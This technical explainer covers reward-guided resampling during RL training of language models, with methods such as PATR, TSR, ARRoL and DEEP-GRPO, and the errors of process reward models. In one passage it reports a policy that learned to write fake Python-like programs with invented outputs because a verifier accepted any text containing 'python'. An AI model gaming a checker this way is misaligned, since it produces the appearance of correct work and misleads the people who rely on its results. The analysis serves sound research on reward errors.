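# How reward-guided resampling during RL rollouts can amplify reward model errors

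## Rollouts, process reward models and resampling

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, rating the attempts, and making attempts like the better-rated ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over what to write or do next, and each attempt is called a *rollout*. Rollouts usually run from start to finish independently of each other. In reward-guided resampling, however, a separate model rates unfinished rollouts, and the training system copies those with high ratings, drops those with low ones, and has the policy continue each copy separately.

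Resampling is attractive because it can save compute. Long rollouts take a lot of compute and many go wrong early, so a system that can tell which ones have gone wrong doesn't have to finish them. But the ratings usually come from a learned reward model, which makes mistakes. If the model overrates some kind of bad beginning, the system will fill its set of rollouts with copies of that beginning, and the policy will then learn from them. Does resampling help training, or does it multiply the reward model's mistakes and build them into the policy?

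### One problem and eight partial solutions

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models on arithmetic tasks, including the problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. Suppose a policy begins eight rollouts on this problem and the system halts each one after its first step. The text so far is the rollout's *prefix*. In three prefixes, the policy correctly subtracts the second number from the first and gets −661.119. In one, it correctly adds the two positive numbers first. In two, it makes an error in the subtraction. In the other two, it starts writing a Python-like program, although it cannot run the program and will have to make up the output. Egashira and colleagues saw a model acquire this habit, and in the sample they print, it arrived at −33.054.

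The *true value* of a prefix is the probability that the current policy, continuing from it, reaches the right answer. Its *score* is the number the rating model gives it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| First step | Prefixes | True value of each | Score of each | Expected copies, whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts first, correctly | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Adds the positive numbers first, correctly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
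| Subtracts first, with a slip | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Opens a Python-like program | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The system now resamples by drawing eight prefixes with replacement from the eight it has, with probabilities proportional to their scores. The scores add up to 4.0, so the expected number of copies of each prefix is twice its score. The two programs grow to an average of 3.6 of the eight places. They are *overrated*, meaning that their scores are higher than their true value warrants. The prefix that adds first is *underrated*. It was the most likely of the eight to succeed, but 54% of the time it isn't picked in any of the eight draws.

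Resampling lowers the average number of right answers among the eight rollouts from 3.7 to 3.4. If the scores had equalled the true values, it would have raised the average to 6.0. Whether resampling helps therefore depends on how accurate the scores are and on what the training algorithm does with the finished rollouts.

### The training loop

Two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, dominate current pipelines, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and judges the actual result against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which saves the cost of the second network by comparing attempts at the same task with one another. One round of training goes like this:

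1. The policy samples a *group* of rollouts for each task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A *verifier* gives each finished rollout a *reward*. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with a key, a test suite that runs the code, or another model. Often the reward is simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each rollout, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
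4. The update makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the text of rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the group succeeds, the formula gives each success √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). If three of eight rollouts succeed, that comes to about +1.29 for the successes and −0.77 for the failures. A lone success in eight gets +2.65. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the task teaches the policy nothing in that round.

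A rollout's advantage thus depends on the other rollouts in its group. This is also why GRPO often uses far more samples per task than PPO does, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of verifier errors, describes two variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. Both still compare rollouts within a group, so changing which rollouts make up the group, as resampling does, changes what the policy learns.

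The advantage also applies to the whole rollout. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same value, even in the poor steps of a successful attempt. The algorithm limits how far one round can move the policy by clipping the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities and by adding a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. These limits don't ensure that the policy moves in the right direction.

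### Scores are estimates of true value

The scores for unfinished rollouts typically come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model that reads a prefix and returns a number meant to show how likely it is to end in success. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, make this exact. The true value of a prefix x is

$$V^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{final reward} \mid \text{the model continues from } x\,]$$

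and a PRM is an estimate of V\*. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a verifier that makes no mistakes, the expectation is just the probability of success.

V\* normally can't be computed exactly, because it averages over every possible continuation, so builders of PRMs approximate it from examples. Some pay people to label each step of many solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to complete the solution from a given step eight times, and a program to check how many completions reach the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that do, which is a direct but rough measurement of the step's true value. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. For convenience, the PRM was trained on the hard labels. A step from which one completion in ten succeeds gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time, so even a PRM that reproduced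 its training labels perfectly would overrate it.

The true value of a prefix also depends on the policy that completes it. A stronger policy may succeed from a prefix where a weaker one usually fails, so true values change throughout training while a fixed PRM's estimates do not. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) proves that even modest errors that look harmless at any single step can compound as a text grows longer.

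The score used to choose which prefixes continue need not be the reward used in the advantage formula. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate in a system that branches from high-scoring prefixes but takes its rewards only from the outcome of the task. Other designs merge them. One version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses the PRM's step scores directly in the advantage, because a check of the final answer doesn't show which steps helped. But PRMs are learned models and can be biased, miscalibrated or open to exploitation, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. If the score and reward are separate, the verifier still checks the outcome of an overrated prefix, whereas an error in a score that is also the reward goes directly into the update.

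### The resampling cycle

Statisticians have long used resampling in *particle filters*, also known as sequential Monte Carlo. A particle filter keeps a set of guesses in parallel, the *particles*, and revises the set as evidence comes in; locating a moving robot is a classic use. With a language model each particle is a prefix, and the PRM's scores take the place of the evidence. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe a cycle of three operations:

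1. Propagate: the policy extends each of the N prefixes by one step, such as a line of reasoning.
2. Weight: the PRM scores the N longer prefixes, and the algorithm turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. Resample: the algorithm draws N prefixes with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight.

The cycle then repeats until all rollouts have finished. The number of particles stays at N throughout. Copies of a prefix start out identical but diverge because the policy samples a different continuation for each.

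The rule for turning scores into weights sets the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly the draw favours high scorers. In the arithmetic example, the weights were proportional to the scores, so a prefix at 0.9 was 4.5 times as likely to fill a given place as one at 0.2. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential of the score, which cuts that factor to about 2. Golowich and colleagues divide a prefix's new score by its score one step earlier. A prefix that stays at 0.9 then gets no further boost, because it has already had its extra copies, whereas the exponential rule gives it extra copies in every round.

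Two older procedures also use a model's scores to choose among attempts. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N complete solutions, the PRM scores them, and the highest scorer becomes the answer. Because selection happens only at the end, a scoring mistake can spoil the choice but can't affect what the solutions contain. *Beam search* selects during generation, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it as alternating between generation and evaluation. At each step it selects only the top scorers, without any randomness, and then extends each of them several times. On the arithmetic problem, resampling left three places for the correct subtractions. A beam search that kept the best two prefixes and continued each four times would keep only the two programs, and on average 0.8 of its eight rollouts would succeed.

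The main argument for drawing at random is that it tolerates imperfect scores, and there is some evidence for this in question answering. Puri and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a budget of 64 solutions per problem on 500 competition problems. It solved 46.6% with best-of-N and 59.6% with particle filtering. However, the model's weights were fixed, and it needed only one good answer per problem. In training, the policy learns from every rollout in the group, so a group that is good for finding one answer may be a poor one to learn from.

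### Three possible harms

Bad scores can do damage in three ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

*Wasted sampling* is the mildest problem. It wastes computation and slows learning. Resampling is supposed to prevent it: Li and colleagues complain that ordinary rollouts use their sampling budget on dead ends, such as an agent repeating the same tool call, and give promising states too little attention. But if the reward model overrates a prefix, resampling directs too many rollouts to that prefix instead. In the example, 3.6 of the eight places go to programs that succeed one time in ten. If the verifier is sound, though, most of those rollouts get a reward of 0. As long as another rollout in the group succeeds, their negative advantages make the policy less likely to start a program next time.

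*Lost diversity* means that the group holds fewer distinct approaches than it has members. Copies share their opening steps, and any approach that receives no copy, even a good one, is gone for that round. This can happen even without errors in the scores. With eight equal scores, any given prefix has a 34% chance of receiving no copy. Errors make the loss worse, and Giannone and colleagues find that PRMs tend to give overconfident scores early on, when the opening steps carry little information about the outcome. A few prefixes then take most of the places, and the effective sample size, a measure of how many particles really count, drops. Lost diversity also hurts training, because similar rollouts are more likely to succeed or fail together, and a group with equal rewards produces no update.

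*Reinforced wrong behaviour* is the most serious harm, and it needs a second failure. Where the verifier supplies the reward, a high score alone cannot give a rollout a positive advantage. The verifier must also accept the result, either by mistake or because it checks only the final answer and flawed steps led to a correct one. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. For example, Egashira and colleagues set their verifier to accept any output containing the word "python", and the policy learned to write mock Python-like programs with arbitrary results. They sampled their rollouts independently, so this harm can occur without resampling. Resampling could expose the policy to more of these programs. With the scores in the table, it raises the expected number in a group from 2 to 3.6 before the policy has learned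 anything.

The effect of resampling also depends on whether errors repeat. For verifiers, Egashira and colleagues distinguish random noise from systematic error. Random noise flips a verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the output. Systematic error depends on the query and the output, so a policy can learn to trigger it. The same distinction applies to scores. An *independent error* arises afresh for each prefix, so one mock program scores 0.9 and the next 0.1. A *shared error* recurs in all prefixes of one kind. Independent errors can still ruin a single group, because every copy inherits the faults of its source prefix, but over thousands of groups they do not push the policy in a consistent direction. A shared error pushes the policy the same way whenever that kind of prefix appears, and a larger group does not reduce the effect. With 800 prefixes in the same proportions as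 the original eight, the mock programs would still take 45% of the places.

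## How current RL training uses scores to steer rollouts

Generating rollouts is often the slowest part of RL training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter outputs, it took 49%. Some of that time goes into groups whose rewards are all equal, so intervening early might save compute and give the policy more to learn from. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey were reported both to make rollouts more efficient to run and to reduce the amount of rollout work that learning requires.

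Four methods from 2026 steer rollouts in different ways. PATR extends the rollouts with the best scores, TSR trains only on the rollouts selected by a search, ARRoL drops rollouts to balance right and wrong answers, and DEEP-GRPO restarts failed attempts from partway through. None follows the particle filter's cycle exactly, so results about particle filters apply to them only in part.

### PATR extends the best-scored branches

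Li and colleagues designed PATR (process-scorer guided adaptive tree rollout) for agents, which work through a task over many turns of action and observation. Their main test is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which the agent has to search a code repository, edit files and check its fix. With the settings for that test, PATR builds the group for one task like this:

1. The policy starts four rollouts, or branches.
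2. It continues each branch for up to 13 turns. Branches that finish in that time go into the group.
3. A PRM gives every branch still running a score between 0 and 1. It reads the task and the last ten turns, and PATR takes its score for the latest turn.
4. PATR replaces each of the two highest scorers with two children. The children share everything up to that point, and the policy continues them separately.
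5. PATR stops any other branch whose score is more than 0.5 below the median of the running branches, and any that has repeated the same action six times. Stopped branches also go into the group.
6. The remaining branches carry on, and the cycle returns to step 2 until no branch is running. Since rollouts end after 50 turns at most, there are up to three rounds of scoring.

The GRPO update then takes its rewards from the outcome of the task.

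PATR is gentler than the resampling in the arithmetic example. Suppose it starts with one branch of each kind from that example, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. It gives two children each to the mock program and the correct subtraction, and keeps the other two branches, including the one that adds first, which has a low score but the best chance of success. Programs grow from one in four branches to two in six, whereas drawing four branches in proportion to their scores would raise their share to 47% on average. No branch is stopped for its score, because the median is 0.4 and no score can be 0.5 below that. A low score can stop a branch only when the median is above 0.5. But if the PRM keeps scoring programs highest, both programs get children in the next round, and programs then make up four of eight branches.

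A 4-billion-parameter model trained with PATR resolved 27.2% of the issues, compared with 22.2% after ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. A version of PATR that uses a language model as a judge instead of a PRM reached 26.0%. Li and colleagues combine the judge's score with a hand-written rule that penalises repeated actions and premature finishes. They explain that the rule helps most when the judge scores repetitive branches too highly, a shared error in its scores.

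PATR's results depended heavily on how it distributed the extra children. Giving three children to one branch adds two branches per round, the same number as giving two children to each of two branches, but the share of resolved issues fell to 22.0%, no better than GRPO. In the arithmetic example, that rule would fill half the group with programs after one round. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced diversity. Score errors could also have caused it, since one mistake about the top scorer would misdirect every extra branch, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Selecting less strictly did little harm. The share of resolved issues was still 26.6% when PATR gave children to four branches per round, which meant that all four original branches got them in the first round regardless of their scores.

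These differences are uncertain because one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives every figure a standard error of about 2 points, and Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their test of the scoring interval also looks noisy, because scoring every 15 turns instead of every 13 lowered performance by 3.8 points, while scoring every 20 turns lowered it by only 2.6.

Leaving the stopped branches out of the group lowered the result from 27.2% to 25.8% with the PRM and from 26.0% to 23.4% with the judge. Li and colleagues argue that failures give the update a useful contrast. However, a stopped branch counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded, so a score that is too low can determine the branch's reward.

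They also warn that their PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, may favour actions that produce longer responses. That would be a shared error, and PATR would give more children to branches with longer responses across tasks. The trained agent took slightly fewer turns than the GRPO agent, 24.4 against 25.8 on average, but this doesn't rule out the bias because each turn could have become longer.

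### TSR trains only on the winners of a search

PATR's scores decide how many continuations a branch gets, but every branch ends up in the group. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *TSR*, let the search decide which rollouts the policy learns from at all. TSR (trajectory-search rollouts), which first appeared in February 2026, produces 16 rollouts per task in one of three ways:

- Best-of-N: the policy completes 32 rollouts, and TSR keeps the 16 with the highest rewards.
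- Beam search: TSR keeps two prefixes running. At each turn the policy proposes four actions in total, TSR tries them out in the environment, and the two prefixes with the highest accumulated scores continue. Eight separate searches supply the 16 rollouts.
- Lookahead: the policy proposes four actions, TSR plays each one forward for up to two more turns, and the search commits to the action with the best total score. Sixteen separate searches supply the rollouts.

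The update excludes the losing candidates. This can help when early mistakes are irreversible, as in Sokoban, a puzzle where a box pushed into a corner stays there. The other two main tests are FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and WebShop, where it must find and buy a product matching a description.

The scores in these tests are mostly simple measures of progress. For FrozenLake, the score is minus the distance to the goal, minus another 5 for landing in a hole. For WebShop, it combines milestones, such as reaching a product page, with word overlap between the request and the current page. Both tasks give the actual reward only for success. Sokoban already rewards each step, and TSR uses those rewards as scores.

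Beam search gave the best results. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised average success over three runs from 43.7% to 52.3% on Sokoban, from 48.7% to 60.7% on FrozenLake and from 70.3% to 85.3% on WebShop, compared with a baseline that sampled rollouts independently. Both methods trained only on the quarter of tasks whose rewards varied most. Best-of-N gained only 2 to 4 points. Sampling more did not match beam search on FrozenLake, where generating four times as many independent rollouts raised the baseline only to 49.8%.

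Search also changes what the policy trains on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PATR skews its groups but do not measure by how much. Djuhera and colleagues do measure the shift in TSR, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. At each turn they take the candidate actions a that the policy has proposed, and compare the policy's own probabilities for them, q_π, with the probabilities that result from the search's selection, q_TSR:

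$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{TSR}} \,\|\, q_\pi) = \sum_a q_{\mathrm{TSR}}(a)\,\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{TSR}}(a)}{q_\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the policy gives each of two moves a 50% probability. The divergence is 0.02 if the search picks one of them 60% of the time, and 0.49 if it picks that move 95% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues average the divergence over turns and treat it as a local measure, which does not give the distance between whole rollouts. They then widened the beam on FrozenLake. The number of searches in the second column follows from their settings.

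| Prefixes kept per search | Searches per group | Average KL per turn | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.02 | 60.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 61.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.14 | 60.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.31 | 53.8% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.48 | 45.1% |

With the widest beam, the policy ended up below the 48.7% baseline, although the search used 3.75 times as much rollout compute. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the chosen rollouts had moved too far from the policy for it to learn from them through clipped updates.

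Their settings leave room for other explanations. The search kept half of the actions it proposed at every width, but a wider beam drew the group from fewer searches. At width 20, a single search supplied all 16 rollouts, and because prefixes with higher scores receive more of the proposals, the whole group could come from just a few of them. The decline begins at that width, so lost diversity may account for part of it.

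The score may also have contributed, because it counts the rows and columns between the agent and the goal and ignores detours around holes. It therefore overrates squares that are close to the goal but cut off from it, and a wide search has more chances to find such squares.

### ARRoL balances the group and DEEP-GRPO restarts failures

ARRoL, the method in *Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead uses scores to aim for groups in which about half the answers are right. This maximizes the variance of the rewards, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p.

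In ARRoL, the policy starts 16 rollouts on a maths problem. When a rollout reaches 512 tokens, a small network scores it from the policy's internal activations. ARRoL converts the score into a probability of success based on how earlier rollouts with similar scores turned out. It then drops about half the rollouts at random, with odds meant to bring the group closer to an even mix of successes and failures. The remaining rollouts run to the end and receive rewards based on a check of their final answers. The dropped rollouts are not used in the update.

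ARRoL never copies a prefix, so a scoring mistake can remove a good rollout but can't duplicate a bad one. To keep each group balanced between successes and failures, it favours promising rollouts when most of the group is likely to fail and doubtful ones when most of it is likely to succeed. The small network keeps learning from the rewards of finished rollouts, so unlike a fixed PRM, it can adjust its estimates as the policy changes. Across four models, ARRoL raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 2.3 to 2.9 points over GRPO, and training ran 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

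DEEP-GRPO does without a PRM. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, let eight rollouts finish and then go back into the ones that failed. In each failed rollout the method picks one point, the pivot, and the policy writes eight new continuations from there. The probability of choosing a point depends only on r, its position as a fraction of the rollout's length:

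$$Q(r) \propto r^2 \cdot \sigma(wr + b)$$

The factor r² gives more weight to late points, which ordinary sampling seldom reaches. The second factor, the logistic function σ, estimates the chance that at least one continuation will succeed, and the method fits w and b to the results of earlier restarts. This factor gives more weight to early points, because rollouts are harder to rescue from late ones. Guo and colleagues tested 6,346 points in 636 failed rollouts, and by their fit the odds of recovery at the end of a rollout are about one thirteenth of those at the start. Position is only a rough guide, ranking a recoverable point above an unrecoverable one 68% of the time.

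The update compares the eight continuations only with one another and leaves out the beginning they share. Guo and colleagues kept the continuations separate from ordinary rollouts because they saw accuracy fall late in training when other tree methods pooled the two.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 67.7% with DEEP-GRPO. With GRPO, it reached 64.1% using eight rollouts per problem and 66.2% using 64. DEEP-GRPO achieved this gain without reducing variety. With 128 tries per problem, the untrained model found at least one right answer for 91.4% of problems, the GRPO model for 88.4% and the DEEP-GRPO model for 92.9%.

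Concentrating the extra samples helped in DEEP-GRPO but hurt in PATR. For the same training time, DEEP-GRPO did better with one pivot and eight continuations than with two pivots and four continuations each. A likely reason for the difference is that PATR's extra children take up a large part of the group, while DEEP-GRPO keeps its eight independent rollouts and compares the continuations separately.

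Without a PRM, prefixes can't get extra samples from being overrated, but the verifier's mistakes still matter. With Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier, for example, every failed attempt that didn't use the trick would give the policy eight more chances to find it.

### How much of the gain comes from the score

An improvement over GRPO doesn't show that the score helped, because these methods also change the number of rollouts and how they branch. A fair test keeps the branching but selects rollouts at random instead of by score.

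Li and colleagues ran this test for PATR. They started a tree from the same number of branches but chose at random which ones to extend, and it resolved 24.8% of the SWE-Bench issues. About half of the 5-point gain over GRPO therefore doesn't depend on scores. The PRM added the other 2.4 points, or 12 issues out of 500, which is close to the sampling error. ARPO, which branches where the policy is uncertain and doesn't judge quality, reached 25.4%.

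Another test of PATR used FrozenLake, with a score that included the length of the shortest safe path to the goal. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, PATR reached 75.8%, GRPO 66.5% and random branching 56.3%, so branching at random did considerably worse than not branching. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PATR beat random branching by only 1.6 points. Because the score used the map of the grid, these results can't show how well a PRM would do.

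For ARRoL, the equivalent test is to drop the same share of rollouts at random. The results below are averages over MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. (The headings of this comparison name three other benchmarks, but its ARRoL figures are identical to those that Xu and colleagues report for these.)

| Model | GRPO, nothing dropped | Random dropping | ARRoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
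| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.9% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

On these benchmarks, using the score made up for the larger model's losses from random dropping and gave the smaller model a net gain. The groups also became more balanced between right and wrong answers, as the average share of right answers rose from 32% to 40% for the larger model and from 14% to 23% for the smaller.

Another ARRoL experiment shows that dropping rollouts based on poor scores can hurt performance. In a 50-step training run, ARRoL with an untrained scoring network reached 27.15% on OlympiadBench, below the 29.26% that GRPO reached without dropping any rollouts. With five warm-up steps for the network, ARRoL reached 29.56%.

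Djuhera and colleagues varied how TSR uses the score and, separately, which score it uses. When the progress score only selected among finished rollouts, success rose from 48.7% to 55.6% on FrozenLake and from 70.3% to 79.2% on WebShop. More than half of TSR's gain on both tasks is thus available without steering anything midway. Using the same score in a beam search added another 5.1 and 6.1 points. They then kept the beam search and changed the score:

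| Score used in the beam search | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward so far, usually zero | 53.4% | 75.9% |
| Learned model that predicts success | 57.6% | 81.4% |
| Progress measure with strong noise | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Progress measure with moderate noise | 56.2% | 80.8% |
| Progress measure | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| Average reward of sampled continuations | 59.1% | 82.9% |

The method in the last row estimates the true value of each prefix directly, which requires extra rollouts. It does no better than the progress measure, which suggests that the progress measure was already a good guide on these tasks. The learned model is the closest to a PRM. It predicts eventual success from what the agent has seen so far, and it did 3 to 4 points worse than the progress measure. Using the same kind of learned model as the scorer, TSR also raised success from 69.8% to 84.7% on ALFWorld,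 a set of household tasks, and from 20.4% to 31.5% on AppWorld, which tests the use of several apps. Neither of those two results has a control that replaces the score with random choice.

The rows with noise show results with deliberately corrupted scores. The noise had a standard deviation of a quarter or half the range of scores at each turn. It lowered results by 4 to 5 points, and doubling it made little further difference. But the noise averaged zero and was drawn at random for each candidate, so the errors were independent. None of these experiments adds a shared error to the score, such as a bonus for long responses, and checks whether the policy learns it.

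The closest comparison for DEEP-GRPO is Tree-GRPO, which branches at random points. On two sets of questions that require several searches, DEEP-GRPO scored 45.1% and 43.9%, while Tree-GRPO scored 42.4% and 43.7%. The two methods also differ in their updates, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to the choice of pivot.

| Method | What gets a score | How strongly the score selects | Do the losers stay in the group? | Source of the reward |
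|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATR | Running branches, every 13 turns | The top two get two children each; only a score far below the median stops a branch | Yes, and stopped branches count as failures | Outcome of the task |
| TSR, beam search | The result of each proposed action | Two of four prefixes continue at every turn | No | Task reward from the environment |
| TSR, best-of-N | Finished rollouts | The best 16 of 32 remain | No | Task reward from the environment |
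| ARRoL | Each rollout once, at 512 tokens | About half survive a random draw that aims for balance | No | Check of the final answer |
| DEEP-GRPO | Positions within failed rollouts | A random draw picks one pivot per failure, favouring late but recoverable points | Yes, all eight original rollouts stay | Check of the final answer |

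## What process reward models get wrong

All of these steering methods depend on the PRM's scores, and a PRM's typical mistakes depend largely on how its builders labelled the training data. Most PRMs are language models with an added layer that outputs a number after each step, trained to match labels on the steps of many example solutions. Some builders use labels from people, some use another language model as a judge, and some sample continuations from each step. People and judges mark a step as correct or incorrect, while sampled continuations measure how often solutions succeed from that step, which is the quantity needed for resampling.

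### How the labels shape the errors

PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, has about 712,000 labelled steps, all from solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset. According to *StepWiser* (2025), human labelling is generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets. Even when a human label correctly marks a step as right, it can misstate the step's true value. A correct opening to a problem that the policy almost never solves gets full marks, although its true value is close to zero.

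Sampled continuations directly measure success, but only that of the model that writes them, the completer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compared labels based on such continuations with human labels on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first faulty step. Four completers each wrote eight continuations from every step, and the first step from which none of a completer's continuations succeeded counted as its predicted error. On problems that were hard for a completer, the prediction tended to come too early, because the completer failed even from correct steps. Other predictions came too late, because the completer corrected the faulty step and kept succeeding until more mistakes accumulated.

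If the policy repairs a faulty step as reliably as the completer does, the prefix has a high true value and deserves its high score. It is overrated only if the policy repairs it less often. A separate problem is that faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck. A verifier that checks only answers counts this as a success, so even a perfect estimate of true value favours the faulty prefix. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter maths model. A substantial share contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems.

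Model judges take little work to set up but are erratic. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words of a judge's instructions could shift its results by 3 to 4 points. Some judges tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit without giving a verdict. Fine-tuning on 1,000 example checks that matched the human labels in PRM800K largely fixed these problems and raised the smallest judge's result by more than 70 points.

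Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from each source and tested them on ProcessBench. They scored each PRM by F1, which here is the harmonic mean of its accuracy in finding the first faulty step in flawed solutions and its accuracy in accepting flawless ones. GSM8K has the easiest problems and Omni-MATH the hardest.

| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four problem sets |
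|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

When the same PRMs chose the best of eight finished solutions, the one trained on the larger set of continuation labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Picking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test, which counts only final answers and so does not penalize a PRM for tolerating flawed reasoning. The gap is only one percentage point, but it suggests a trade-off for resampling. A PRM trained on continuation labels may waste fewer rollouts, while one trained on human labels may make fewer copies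 of faulty reasoning that happens to succeed.

### How well PRMs find faulty steps

Better data has raised these scores. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed on the location of the first error. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an average F1 of 73.5, and a version with 72 billion parameters reached 78.3. The Skywork PRM that PATR used reached 42.1. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported 75.8 for a PRM with 14 billion parameters. All of these scored below o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, which reached 87.9 as a judge.

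PRMs do worse on the mistakes that a check of the final answer would also miss. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Averaged over the four problem sets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the faulty step in 53.9% of them and the Skywork PRM in 27.8%. The Skywork PRM and several others gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues infer that these models judge mainly by the final answer, which isn't available yet when a resampling system scores a partial solution.

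There is less evidence about agents. On Agent Error Bench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in an agent's run, the 14-billion-parameter model from *GPRM* found it 54.0% of the time, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt. PATR's PRM has a harder task because it must score runs before they end.

### Why early prefixes are hard to score

An exploratory step can look like a mistake until a later step uses it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing a PRM with and without access to the steps that follow. Without them, the PRM located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, located it incorrectly in 37.6%, and missed it in 13.2%. With them, incorrect locations fell to 15.7%, largely because the PRM stopped treating useful detours as errors. Those later steps don't exist yet during a rollout, so their PRM can score a prefix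 in a search only after the policy has generated the rest of the solution, which uses the computation that resampling is supposed to save.

Early prefixes also contain little information about the outcome. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and all its opening steps look sensible. Their true values are close to 0.5, because success depends mostly on steps the policy hasn't written yet. If a PRM gives one opening 0.8 and another 0.4, most of the difference is error, but resampling in proportion to the scores still gives the first opening twice as many copies as the second.

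The training labels are also noisy at this stage. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard deviation falls to 0.08 when the true rate is 0.95, as in a nearly finished solution that is going well.

### How scores go out of date

Since true values change as the policy trains, even a PRM that starts out exactly right will become wrong. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score s(x) into two parts:

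$$s(x) - V_{\text{new}}(x) = \big[s(x) - V_{\text{old}}(x)\big] + \big[V_{\text{old}}(x) - V_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

Here V_old is the true value for the policy that supplied the training labels, and V_new is the true value for the policy now using the PRM. The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the change of policy.

Qiao and colleagues examined both parts on maths problems with images. With the policy unchanged, the PRM's errors centred on zero for a familiar type of problem and were much larger on a geometry set held out of training. When they switched to a weaker policy, the PRM overestimated that policy's chances of success on both problem sets.

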